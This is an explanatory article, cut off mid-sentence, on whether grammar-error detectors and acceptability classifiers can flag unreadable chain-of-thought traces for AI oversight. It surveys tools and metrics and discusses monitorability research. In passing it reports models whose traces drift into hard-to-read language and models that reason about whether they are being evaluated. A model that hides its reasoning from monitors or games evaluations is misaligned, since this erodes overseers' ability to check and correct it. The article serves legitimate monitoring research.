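# Scoring Chain-of-Thought Text for Grammaticality and Acceptability

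## Reasoning traces, well-formed sentences and followable arguments

Many current language models write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. On a mathematics problem, the model might restate the question, try a method, find a mistake, start again and arrive at a number, and the trace can run to thousands of words. Scoring a trace for grammaticality and acceptability means running it through a program that judges whether sentences are well formed, in the hope that low scores will identify traces that people can no longer read. Developers built such programs for human prose, such as learners' essays and the example sentences in linguistics papers. Reasoning traces are a rather different kind of text, so the programs may not work on them.

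### Why supervisors want to read traces

A language model that runs as an agent carries out long tasks with little human involvement, so the people responsible for it need a way to find out what it is doing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls a system monitorable to the extent that overseers can find this out. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), they may use the system's actions, its outputs and any other available evidence. The reasoning trace is a valuable part of that evidence because a plan may appear there before the model acts on it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that overseers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning text.

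Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when models reason in human language, overseers can look for the intent to misbehave, and warned that this opportunity might not last. There is decent evidence that reading the traces helps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. The paper also tracked two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability at that scale.

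The outlook has since worsened. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up, and AISI's pre-release testing of new models suggests the same. OpenAI based its conclusion on two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without a trace, and how far it can control the content of its trace. Neither measure has much to do with grammar. A model could do its important reasoning without writing it down and still produce a well-formed trace, so readable text is necessary for monitoring but not enough.

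### How training on outcomes leaves the wording free

Reasoning models get much of their ability from outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) explains that the reward in this method depends on the answer, not on the reasoning before it.

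The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe that shows the mechanism. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained with reinforcement learning alone, skipping the usual earlier stage in which a model imitates worked examples. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. The model made 16 attempts at each question. The training algorithm then gave every attempt an "advantage", a number that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

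advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts use the tags properly and 4 of them reach the right answer. Each of the 4 then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the other 12 about −0.6. A correct attempt gets the same advantage whether it is written in clean prose or in a jumble of fragments.

Training still puts some indirect pressure on the wording. The model's answer depends on its trace, so training favours wording that helps the model reach the answer, whether or not it would help a reader. DeepSeek also penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which should keep the wording closer to that of the earlier model. But the penalty's weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

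*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gave the argument a mathematical form. It defines a model's language drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P ‖ π), averaged over prompts, where P is the probability distribution of human-written reasoning and answers and π is the model's own distribution. The divergence is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows as the model assigns less probability to what people would write. The paper's first theorem states that drift has no upper limit under outcome-based training, even if the expected reward never falls. This is because expected reward depends on the total probability of the right answer across all traces, and probability can move from readable traces to unreadable ones without changing that total. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does put a finite limit on drift, because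 the examples are a fixed distance from human language.

These theorems concern what training permits. Sullivan and Koller expect drift mainly where a model must discover new behaviour to solve its task, and do not think that outcome rewards alone cause it. To test this, they trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics, each both by reinforcement and by imitation. Three other models were then given part of each trace, without the question, and predicted which answer it was leading to. For the Llama and Gemma models, these predictions matched the final answer less often after reinforcement than after imitation. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems before training, there was almost no difference. These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from one dataset, with small language models standing in for human readers.

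Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best expected reward a model can reach, and infer that developers may have to choose between performance and readable traces. This inference seems weaker than the proof. They acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can lie entirely in the answers, with the traces unchanged. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that pairs human-like traces with right answers must be using the words in a new sense. But text can depart from human habits and still be readable. A clear English proof of a previously unproved result would count as drift on this definition, since people hardly ever write it.

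### The case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is an early documented case of a capable model with hard-to-read traces. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but DeepSeek reported that its traces had "poor readability" and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suggested that the mixing came from the underlying model, which had learned mostly from text in those two languages.

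Some of what R1-Zero wrote was understandable. DeepSeek published an excerpt from an intermediate version in which the model interrupts an algebraic derivation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. The prose is unpolished, but anyone who knows some algebra can follow the reasoning.

DeepSeek tried to make the traces of the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, more readable. Human annotators rewrote traces in a conversational style, a language model produced more in the same style, and DeepSeek trained on thousands of these examples before starting reinforcement learning. It also added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language, which slightly reduced performance. Even then, when DeepSeek collected training text from a later R1 checkpoint, it found the output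 "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" and filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

The case is limited evidence about grammar because the developers' summary, "poor readability", does not show how much of the problem came from broken sentences, layout or switching between languages.

### Traces from later models

Some published traces from later models are much stranger. Sullivan and Koller reprint part of a trace by OpenAI's GPT-5, from an evaluation by the independent testing organisation METR, in which "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" appear among stray quotation marks. The technology news site The Decoder described a study of traces in which words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often than in ordinary web text. A few of the odd terms had a fairly steady meaning, such as "watchers", which often stood for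 human overseers. A reader could learn that as jargon, but "illusions" was harder to interpret because its meaning shifted from one place to another.

Traces can also be hard to follow for reasons other than vocabulary. In a post on "metagaming", or reasoning about the test or training set-up instead of the task, OpenAI reported that traces from late in one stage of training were sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to answer simple questions about them, such as whether the model thought it was in an evaluation. Compressed writing can cause difficulty too, as in the style that users of Anthropic's Claude models have nicknamed "Claudish". Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which is grammatical and means that only owners can merge.

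It is hard to say how common strange passages are. Researchers tend to print them because they are strange, and not every developer gives outsiders the full text. OpenAI found in 2025 that most leading models were fairly monitorable, which suggests that such passages did not usually defeat an automated monitor at the time. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said in his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that models already used words in idiosyncratic ways, but that it was unclear how much this hampered monitoring.

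### How a trace can degrade

The following invented examples all concern the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, whose solutions are 2 and 3.

Shorthand drops articles, subjects, verbs or connectives, or replaces them with symbols, as in "Factor: (x−2)(x−3). So 2, 3. Check 2: 4−10+6=0, ok." This falls short only by the standards of edited prose, and a reader who knows algebra can still understand almost all of it.

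Word salad consists of real words that make no recoverable claim, as in "Factor vantage, x minus illusions so roots disclaim three." A trace can also get stuck in a loop, as in "So x is 2 or 3. Let me check. So x is 2 or 3. Let me check." Unlike word salad, a loop can consist entirely of good English sentences. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) classifies such repetition as redundancy, meaning similar steps that add no new information.

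Mixed-language text switches language partway through, as in "The roots multiply to 6 and add to 5, 所以 they are 2 and 3", where 所以 is Chinese for "so". Whether the switch does harm depends on the reader. Sullivan and Koller are unsure that it counts as drift, since bilingual people also switch languages in conversation.

Lastly, a trace can be fluent but empty: "Considering the structure of the equation, we see that its roots arise naturally, which confirms our approach." The sentence is well formed but contains no step towards the roots. A subtler, related problem occurs when a familiar word changes what it refers to. In a problem about dog grooming, one of Sullivan and Koller's small models confused the cost of the grooming with the cost of the dog.

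### Why a cheap score is attractive

Training produces far more text than anyone could read. R1-Zero's run lasted 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million traces. A team could read a sample, but people are slow and do not always agree, and a sample of a few hundred would probably miss a problem that affects one trace in a thousand. A large language model can judge the traces instead, but it costs more to run than a small program, and its judgements may change when the developer updates it.

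A fixed grammar or acceptability scorer always gives the same text the same score. Researchers could run it on all the traces from a training run, plot the average at each checkpoint and see roughly when the writing began to change. They could also send the worst-scoring traces to human readers. DeepSeek already used similar automatic checks for R1. It counted the words in the target language and, when selecting examples, used rules to detect repetition and language mixing. A grammar or acceptability scorer is the natural thing to try for detecting broken sentences as well.

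### Grammatical, acceptable, followable

Grammaticality is whether a sentence conforms to the rules of a grammar, while acceptability is how natural the sentence seems to a speaker. In *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) explain that researchers can measure acceptability by asking people to rate sentences. Grammaticality is a theoretical property that nobody observes directly, and these ratings are the main evidence for it. Lau and colleagues also found that ratings come in degrees, so labelling a sentence "acceptable" or "unacceptable" simplifies what speakers report.

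Ratings depend on meaning and ease of processing as well as grammar, so a sentence's acceptability can differ from its grammaticality. The linguist Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", follows the rules of English, with adjectives before the noun and an adverb after the verb, but has no sensible meaning. The same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are both ungrammatical and meaningless.

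"The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" has a different kind of problem: it is grammatical but hard to process. Linguists call it doubly centre-embedded because one clause sits in the middle of another, which sits in the middle of a third. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. The meaning is ordinary, but a reader has to hold three nouns in memory before reaching the first verb, and most people give up.

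A sentence can also sound acceptable but have no clear meaning. Many people accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" on first hearing, then find they cannot say what it compares.

Followability is a property of a whole trace, or at least of a run of steps. A trace is followable if a reader with the needed knowledge can tell what each step claims and how it supports the next. A proof in algebraic geometry, for example, may be followable only to specialists. Sentence order matters too, since shuffling a clear proof can destroy the argument while leaving every sentence grammatical. A followable trace can still be wrong. If it states that 7 × 8 = 54 and builds on that, a reader can follow the step and so catch the mistake. The written steps also may not be what produced the model's answer, even if a reader can follow them.

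A line of reasoning can therefore be well formed or followable without being both. Each line in the table is an invented attempt to show that the square of an odd number n is odd.

| | Followable | Not followable |
|---|---|---|
| **Well formed** | "Since n is odd, we can write n = 2k + 1, so n² = 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd." | "Because the square reflects the nature of n, the parity condition balances, and the result follows." |
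| **Not well formed** | "n odd → n = 2k+1. Square: 4k²+4k+1. First two even, plus 1, odd. Done." | "n odd the vantage of square, parity parity marinade 4k so therefore odd is." |

A grammar or acceptability scorer separates well-formed text from ill-formed text, while a supervisor wants to separate reasoning that a reader can follow from reasoning that nobody can. The scorer raises a false alarm when it flags ungrammatical reasoning that a reader can follow, and it misses a problem when it passes grammatical reasoning that nobody can follow. How much these errors matter depends on which kinds of traces a model produces. Scoring grammar might be good enough for a model whose bad traces are mostly word salad, but it would be close to useless for one whose bad traces are fluent and empty.

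## How grammatical-error detectors find and count errors

A grammatical-error detector marks each error it finds in a text, and a score is usually some count of those marks. Most detectors come from software that helps people correct their own writing. Some compare the text with a list of known mistakes, some predict an edit for each word, and others rewrite the sentence, after which a second program compares the rewrite with the original.

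The sentence "This are gramamtical sentence" is a convenient test for all of these detectors. It has the wrong verb form, a missing article and a misspelling. The corrected version is "This is a grammatical sentence".

### Matching known mistakes

LanguageTool is an open-source checker that works mainly from hand-written rules. It splits the text into sentences using the language-specific rules described in LanguageTool's *Customizing sentence segmentation in SRX rules*. It then splits each sentence into words, looks up each word's part of speech and compares the result with the patterns in its hand-written rules. According to LanguageTool's *Development Overview*, these patterns describe errors, not correct sentences. Text that matches none of them therefore passes, however odd it is.

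A pattern can name particular words, parts of speech or both. One rule in the documentation marks "bed" or "bat" if the next word is "English" or "attitude", and suggests "bad". When a rule matches, the program returns the position of the possible error, a message and any suggested corrections, as LanguageTool's *Java API* shows.

In the test sentence, a spelling check would mark "gramamtical" because no dictionary contains it. A rule that matches "this" followed by "are" would mark the verb, but it would need exceptions for correct sentences such as "People who do this are rare". LanguageTool lets rule writers add these exceptions as "antipatterns". The missing article is harder to catch. A rule could match a form of "be", an adjective, a singular noun and the end of the sentence, but it would fail if the tagger didn't recognise "gramamtical" as an adjective. One error can hide another in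 this way, and similar failures could happen often in a trace full of variable names and invented words.

### Predicting an edit for each word

*GECToR* (Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues, 2020) treated correction as a labelling task. The system, built at Grammarly, uses a neural network to represent each word in context. One output layer estimates how likely the word is to be wrong, and another chooses one of 5,000 tags. One tag keeps the word, one deletes it, 3,802 replace it with a particular other word, and 1,167 insert a particular word or punctuation mark after it. The remaining 29 make grammatical changes, such as turning a plural noun into a singular one or changing a verb's form.

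For the test sentence, GECToR should keep "This" and "sentence", change "are" to "is" and replace "gramamtical" with "grammatical". The missing "a" also has to go in after "are", but each word can have only one tag at a time, so GECToR applies its tags and runs again on the new sentence, where a second pass can insert "a". *Ensembling and Knowledge Distilling of Large Sequence Taggers for Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) describes up to four such passes. Most corrections happen in the early passes. On one test set, Omelianchuk and colleagues' best single model had made 934 corrections after two passes and 958 after four.

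*An Extended Sequence Tagging Vocabulary for Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) points out that GECToR can correct a misspelling only if the right word is in its output vocabulary, and that it has to learn the many possible misspellings of each word. The paper adds a tag that passes the word to a separate spelling corrector. The limited vocabulary is less of a problem for counting errors, since GECToR's detection layer can still give a word a high error probability when no tag would repair it.

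### Rewriting the sentence and comparing versions

A correction model rewrites a faulty sentence correctly, much as a translation system would translate it. The model outputs only the corrected sentence, so another program has to identify what changed. For English, this program is usually ERRANT, the ERRor ANnotation Toolkit, which Bryant, Felice and Briscoe introduced in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (2017).

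ERRANT first lines up the words of the two versions, preferring to pair words that share a dictionary form or a part of speech. Places where the versions differ become edits. About 50 rules then sort the edits into 25 main types and record whether each word was missing, unnecessary or in need of replacement. The toolkit's documentation, PyPI's *ERRANT v3.0.2*, gives its output for the test sentence:

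| Edit | Type |
|---|---|
| "are" → "is" | Replacement: subject–verb agreement |
| insert "a" | Missing: determiner |
| "gramamtical" → "grammatical" | Replacement: spelling |

ERRANT's error-type labels are fairly reliable. Bryant and colleagues asked five researchers to rate its labels for 200 edits, and the researchers judged about 96% of the labels good or acceptable.

However, ERRANT cannot check whether the original was wrong. If the correction model changes "big" to "wide", ERRANT records an adjective error even if "big" was fine. The count therefore partly measures how freely the model rewrites.

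ERRANT expects one sentence per line in both files, which can cause trouble when a correction model splits a run-on line into two sentences or joins two fragments. *Multilingual Grammatical Error Annotation* (2025) mentions a variant of ERRANT that first finds and resolves mismatched sentence boundaries. Traces contain many run-on lines and fragments, so a team using this method would probably need something similar.

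### Turning detections into a score

The simplest score is the number of errors per 100 words. Another is the share of sentences with at least one error. Wisniewski, Solarski and Nowakowski (2025), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM*, ran LanguageTool on each sentence and used

correctness = 1 ÷ (1 + number of errors)

which they then averaged over sentences. A sentence with no errors scores 1, one error brings it down to 0.5, and three errors to 0.25.

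These scores can diverge. Suppose a trace has 50 words in four sentences, and the detector marks three errors. The error rate is 6 per 100 words wherever the errors fall. If all three are in one sentence, 25% of the sentences have an error and the average correctness is 0.81. If they are in three different sentences, the share rises to 75% and the average falls to 0.63. A garbled passage in an otherwise clean trace resembles the first case, and a trace with a small slip on most lines resembles the second. Reporting an error rate and a sentence share together seems sensible, because either one alone would make this difference harder to see.

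Klöser, Beele and Kraft (2026), in *Profiling German Text Simplification with Model-Fingerprints*, built a more elaborate score from LanguageTool rules. They calculated the share of words without a violation and the share of sub-clauses without one, then squared the harmonic mean of the two. With shares of 0.94 and 0.75, the harmonic mean is 0.83 and the score is 0.70. Squaring makes small numbers of errors more visible, which helps separate nearly perfect texts.

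Klöser and colleagues kept grammar rules separate from simplicity rules. About 85% of five-sentence excerpts from German Wikipedia violated their sentence-length rule, so a score that mixed such style rules with grammar rules would penalize much edited, readable prose. Anyone who publishes a LanguageTool score therefore needs to list the enabled rules. The software version also matters, since newer versions of ERRANT may produce slightly different scores, according to its documentation.

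### Precision, recall and F0.5

To find out how good a detector is, researchers compare its marks with those of human annotators. A mark that matches an annotated error is a true positive. One that matches nothing is a false positive, and an annotated error without a mark is a false negative. Then:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

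F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

F0.5 combines the two into one number and gives more weight to precision. Suppose a text contains ten errors. A cautious detector marks four places and a bold one marks eight:

| Detector | Marks | Correct marks | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Bold | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

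The cautious detector scores higher even though it misses most of the errors. If precision and recall had equal weight (the F1 score), the bold one would score higher, 0.67 to 0.57. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) argues for caution because leaving an error alone does less harm than making a wrong correction, so a system should make a suggestion only when it is quite sure.

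Developers tune their systems accordingly. Omelianchuk and colleagues raised the probability of GECToR's "keep" tag and set it to leave a sentence unchanged when the error probability is below a minimum. On CoNLL-2014, a standard test set of student essays, this raised precision from 66.7% to 77.5% and lowered recall from 49.9% to 40.2%. With these settings, GECToR will probably miss more than half of the errors, at least in essays.

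A detector with low recall can still be used to compare traces if it finds the same share of errors in each one, say 40%. But recall may well differ between ordinary mistakes and the stranger text that training can produce, and the published figures cover only ordinary mistakes.

In many of these figures, an error also counts as found only if the detector proposes the right correction. A system that changes "are" to "was" in the test sentence has found the error but not fixed it. *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that ERRANT can measure detection as well as correction. Detection figures are the better guide for anyone who only wants to count errors.

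### What the systems learned from

GECToR was first trained on nine million sentences containing artificial errors that imitate those people make. It was then trained on about a million sentences from collections of mostly learners' writing, including the National University of Singapore's corpus of learner English and part of the Cambridge Learner Corpus, with human corrections that turn the sentences into standard written prose. LanguageTool isn't trained on text in this way, but its rule writers also had human slips in mind, such as "bed English".

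Traces often depart from that standard, so some kinds of detection will probably turn up in any trace, good or bad:

| What the trace contains | What a detector may report |
|---|---|
| A line that starts with "so" or "n" in lower case | Capitalisation |
| A line without a full stop, or an arrow in place of a verb | Punctuation |
| Variable names, function names, "coeff" for "coefficient" | Unknown word or misspelling |
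| "First two even, plus 1, odd." | Missing article, noun or verb |

GECToR treats a missing full stop as an error. In its developers' worked example, it takes three passes to correct "A ten years old boy go school", and the third pass only adds a full stop. Many lines in a trace end without one, so a similar detector could flag each of them as an error. Formulas cause more false detections unless the researcher masks them first.

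Filtering errors by type is a partial remedy. Researchers can leave out ERRANT's capitalisation, punctuation and spelling types and count only the others, such as verb agreement and word order. LanguageTool lets users switch off categories of rules, and rules that suit only certain registers can be off by default. Fragments are harder to filter, because a missing verb may be harmless shorthand or a sign that the sentence is garbled.

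Error detectors may also miss word salad, such as "Factor vantage, x minus illusions so roots disclaim three." LanguageTool will report nothing unless one of its rules matches part of the sentence. The output of a neural tagger such as GECToR is harder to predict, because GECToR was trained on sentences that an editor could repair with a few changes, and no small set of edits would make this one meaningful. A correction model might rewrite most of the sentence, producing many edits, or might change only a comma. This would need to be tested on real examples.

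### Asking a language model to correct the text

General-purpose language models can also correct text when given suitable instructions. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation based In-Context Demonstrations Retrieval for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, tested four models from 2024. For each test sentence, they gave the model eight corrected or already correct examples, chosen to involve similar errors. On CoNLL-2014, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 60.5% precision, 52.6% recall and an F0.5 of 58.7. GECToR's best single model scored an F0.5 of 65.3 in 2020, with much higher precision and lower recall.

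This pattern fits earlier work, noted by Li and colleagues, showing that language models tend to over-correct, changing text that was already acceptable. Li and colleagues also mention a study in which people rated language models' corrections above those of other systems, so F0.5 may understate how well the models edit. When the corrections are used to count errors, though, an unnecessary change is still a false positive, even if it reads well.

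Wisniewski and colleagues measured the tendency more directly in 17 models with up to 9 billion parameters, using learners' sentences, some of them already correct. They calculated an F1 score for leaving correct sentences unchanged, which also falls when a model leaves faulty sentences alone. For English, the average score across models was 0.12 with a short instruction to correct mistakes and 0.34 when the instruction also asked for minimal changes and no explanations. Part of the difference probably has nothing to do with grammar, since a model that added a remark such as "There are no errors in this text" would count as having changed the sentence. The models are also small by current standards. Even so, the results show how much an error count can depend on the instruction's wording.

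### M-GATE and its difficult sentences

A simpler approach is to ask a model whether a sentence contains an error. At the language-services company RWS, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested 53 models this way in 30 languages in *M-GATE*. The models answered yes or no for 100 sentences per language, half of which contained an error. The main measure was the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect judgements and 0 for judgements no better than chance. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.36 across languages. More than half of the models scored at or below chance.

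The way the sentences were chosen explains much of these low scores. Professional linguists wrote sentences to trick language models, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of a panel of five models misjudged it. Burkert and colleagues then favoured the sentences that the most models had misjudged. The low scores therefore show that these sentences are hard, but they are poor evidence of how well models judge sentences in general.

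This selection affected the scores. The median score across all models tested was 0.19 on sentences that two panel models had got wrong, and −0.35, well below chance, on sentences that four or five had got wrong. The two best models were not on the panel, but they also did worse on sentences that more panel models had got wrong.

Burkert and colleagues also tested five model configurations on 541 sentences excluded from the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 on these, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.89, and GPT-5.4, which had scored −0.16 on the benchmark, scored 0.68. These scores are a much better guide to performance on ordinary errors, but they are probably a little high because the set included only sentences that at most one panel model had misjudged.

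On the benchmark's English sentences, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.59 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.49, both higher than their overall averages. Many of these sentences test fine points of formal usage, such as "it is important that he go" instead of "he goes". A detector that misses this distinction could still be useful for traces, since a reader would understand either version.

M-GATE found that models giving yes-or-no judgements missed errors more often than they raised false alarms. This seems to contradict the evidence of over-correction, but that evidence comes from models rewriting sentences, which gives them many chances to make unnecessary changes. A model that only answers yes or no can easily miss a subtle mistake. Counting a language model's edits may therefore overestimate the errors in a trace, while asking for yes-or-no judgements may underestimate them.

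Repeated runs can also give different answers. At the models' default settings, the best and worst of three M-GATE runs in the same language differed by a median of 22 percentage points in accuracy. Setting the temperature, which controls random variation, to zero makes the answers much more consistent but does not guarantee that they will be identical.

Judging all the text from a training run can also be expensive. Judging M-GATE's 3,000 sentences cost about $0.23 with Gemini 3.5 Flash at minimal reasoning and about $240 with Claude Opus 4.6 using adaptive reasoning, and the cheaper model scored slightly higher. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million training traces had 100 sentences of similar length, judging them all would cost roughly $41,000 with Gemini and $42 million with Claude. GECToR took about 0.2 seconds for one pass over a batch of 128 sentences on a 2017-era graphics processor, so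 one such processor could make a single pass over the same text in about ten days.

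## How acceptability classifiers are trained and what their scores mean

An acceptability classifier gives a whole sentence a single score between 0 and 1. Unlike an error detector, it doesn't show where an error is. It learns from sentences that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. For English, those labels usually come from one collection of linguists' examples, so what the score means depends heavily on what that collection contains.

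### The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability

*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2019) introduced the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). It contains 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics publications, including syntax textbooks, a reference work on verbs and articles on narrow topics such as comparatives. Linguists invent short sentences to show what a language allows and forbids, and mark the unacceptable ones with an asterisk. CoLA uses the original author's judgement as the label wherever possible, and 70.5% of its sentences are labelled acceptable.

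| Sentence | Label | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Betsy buttered the toast." | Acceptable | |
| "Betsy buttered at the toast." | Unacceptable | Syntax |
| "The men would have been all working." | Acceptable | |
| "Maryann should leaving." | Unacceptable | Word form |
| "What did Bill buy potatoes and?" | Unacceptable | Syntax |
| "Kim persuaded it to rain." | Unacceptable | Meaning |

The sentences are short. Warstadt and colleagues print a random sample of ten, which range from 3 to 14 words and average about eight.

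The compilers also edited the examples in ways that matter for reasoning traces. They replaced words outside the 100,000 most frequent in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, so "unscrews" became "detaches". They expanded fragments into full sentences, so "The Bill's book" became "The Bill's book has a red cover", which is still unacceptable. They left out bad examples that relied on invented words, were odd only because of facts about the world, were bad only on one reading, or broke prescriptive rules such as the ban on ending a sentence with a preposition. CoLA therefore has very little text like "Factor: (x−2)(x−3). So 2, 3." A classifier trained on it has to extrapolate to shorthand, formulas and rare words.

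The labels are open to dispute. Five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers, judged 200 of the sentences and agreed with the published labels 86.1% of the time on average. Each student agreed with the group's majority verdict about 93% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because the student's own vote counts towards the majority. The majority verdict contradicted 13% of the labels. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points of this to errors in converting the source PDFs, and the rest to missing context or differences of dialect. A classifier that matched every label would therefore disagree with educated speakers fairly often.

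CoLA's training set has 8,551 sentences from 17 of its source publications. The in-domain development and test sets have another 1,057 sentences from the same publications, and the out-of-domain sets have 1,049 from the remaining six. If a classifier does much worse out of domain, it has probably learned something about the topics and habits of the first 17 publications as well as about English.

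### Fine-tuning an encoder

Most recent classifiers, like GECToR, start from an encoder, a neural network that represents each word in context. Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa are the usual choices. Both learned by predicting hidden words in large amounts of ordinary text. This training can teach them some grammar without grammar labels, because a hidden verb is easier to predict if the network tracks whether the subject is singular.

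Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, labelled set. For CoLA it works like this:

1. The program splits a sentence into words and pieces of words, and adds a special marker at the start.
2. The encoder computes a list of numbers for every piece. The list for the start marker, which has 1,024 numbers in the large version of RoBERTa, serves as a summary of the sentence.
3. A small new layer turns this summary into two scores, *a* for "acceptable" and *u* for "unacceptable".
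4. A function called softmax turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
5. The training algorithm compares the result with the label, then adjusts the new layer and the encoder so that the correct label gets more probability next time.

The softmax step is

P(acceptable) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵘ)

Suppose a sentence scores 2.0 for "acceptable" and −0.5 for "unacceptable". Then P(acceptable) is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 0.61), or about 0.92. The usual measure of error is binary cross-entropy, which for one sentence is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The error here is 0.08 if the correct label is "acceptable" and 2.58 if it is "unacceptable", and training changes the network much more in the second case.

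*RoMe* (Rony, Kovriguina and colleagues, 2022) trained BERT on CoLA with this measure of error, as part of a system for grading machine-written sentences. The classifier labelled 80.6% of the out-of-domain test sentences correctly.

Much of a classifier's grammatical knowledge probably comes from its encoder rather than from CoLA. Warstadt and colleagues used an older kind of network with a fixed encoder, and found that it learned much of what it could from the full training set with only 300 labelled examples. They concluded that training on CoLA mainly taught the classifier to use knowledge already in the encoder, so two CoLA classifiers with different encoders can differ a lot.

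### The Matthews correlation

Accuracy is a poor guide on CoLA because the labels are unbalanced. A program that called every sentence acceptable would be right about 70% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the measure that M-GATE also used:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here a true positive (TP) is an acceptable sentence that the classifier passes, and a true negative (TN) is an unacceptable one that it rejects. A false positive (FP) is an unacceptable sentence that it passes, and a false negative (FN) is an acceptable one that it rejects. An invented classifier might do this on 100 sentences:

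| | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 70 acceptable sentences | 65 (TP) | 5 (FN) |
| 30 unacceptable sentences | 12 (FP) | 18 (TN) |

Its accuracy is 83%. Its MCC is (65 × 18 − 12 × 5) ÷ √(77 × 70 × 23 × 30), or 1,110 ÷ 1,928, which is about 0.58. The MCC is lower because it accepted 12 of the 30 bad sentences. The program that calls everything acceptable has an MCC of 0 by convention, since the formula gives zero divided by zero.

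### Results on familiar and unfamiliar sources

The best of Warstadt and colleagues' own models reached an MCC of 0.341 in domain and 0.281 out of domain. Later systems do far better. *Unveiling the Linguistic Acceptability Judgments of Large Language Models in Multilingual Contexts* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers trained on CoLA with large language models given only an instruction and a choice between "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The table gives some of the results on CoLA's development sets. The last row is the average for the five students, who judged 100 sentences from each set.

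| System | Trained on CoLA? | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with extra features | Yes | 0.725 | 0.565 |
| Suzume-Llama-3-8B | Yes | 0.733 | 0.643 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.708 | 0.638 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 0.738 | 0.669 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.711 | 0.654 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.666 | 0.682 |
| Linguistics students | No | 0.644 | 0.738 |

BERT, whose extra features describe the patterns of attention between words, has the largest drop. It matched the published labels better than the students did in domain, but much worse out of domain. The student samples are small, but they give no sign that the out-of-domain sentences are harder for people. BERT probably learned patterns specific to the 17 training publications. A reasoning trace differs from those publications much more than another syntax paper does, so the out-of-domain figure is more relevant to traces, though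 even it may overstate how well BERT would do on them.

BERT's out-of-domain accuracy was 82.1%, close to that of the invented classifier above. A classifier this accurate could easily accept a large minority of bad sentences.

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist. M-GATE tested some of these newer models in 2026, but on sentences chosen to be difficult, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table.

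Reasoning at length did not help in tests by Xing and colleagues, where neither of two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B beat the original overall. For example, CoLA labels "Mary listens to the Grateful Dead, she gets depressed" acceptable. A reasoning model identified the comma splice and cited its acceptance in informal writing, but still rejected the sentence because formal English does not allow it. Traces are full of comma splices, so a team that asks a language model for acceptability judgements should specify which standard to apply.

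The way of asking matters too. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, asked models whether a sentence was acceptable and computed

P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

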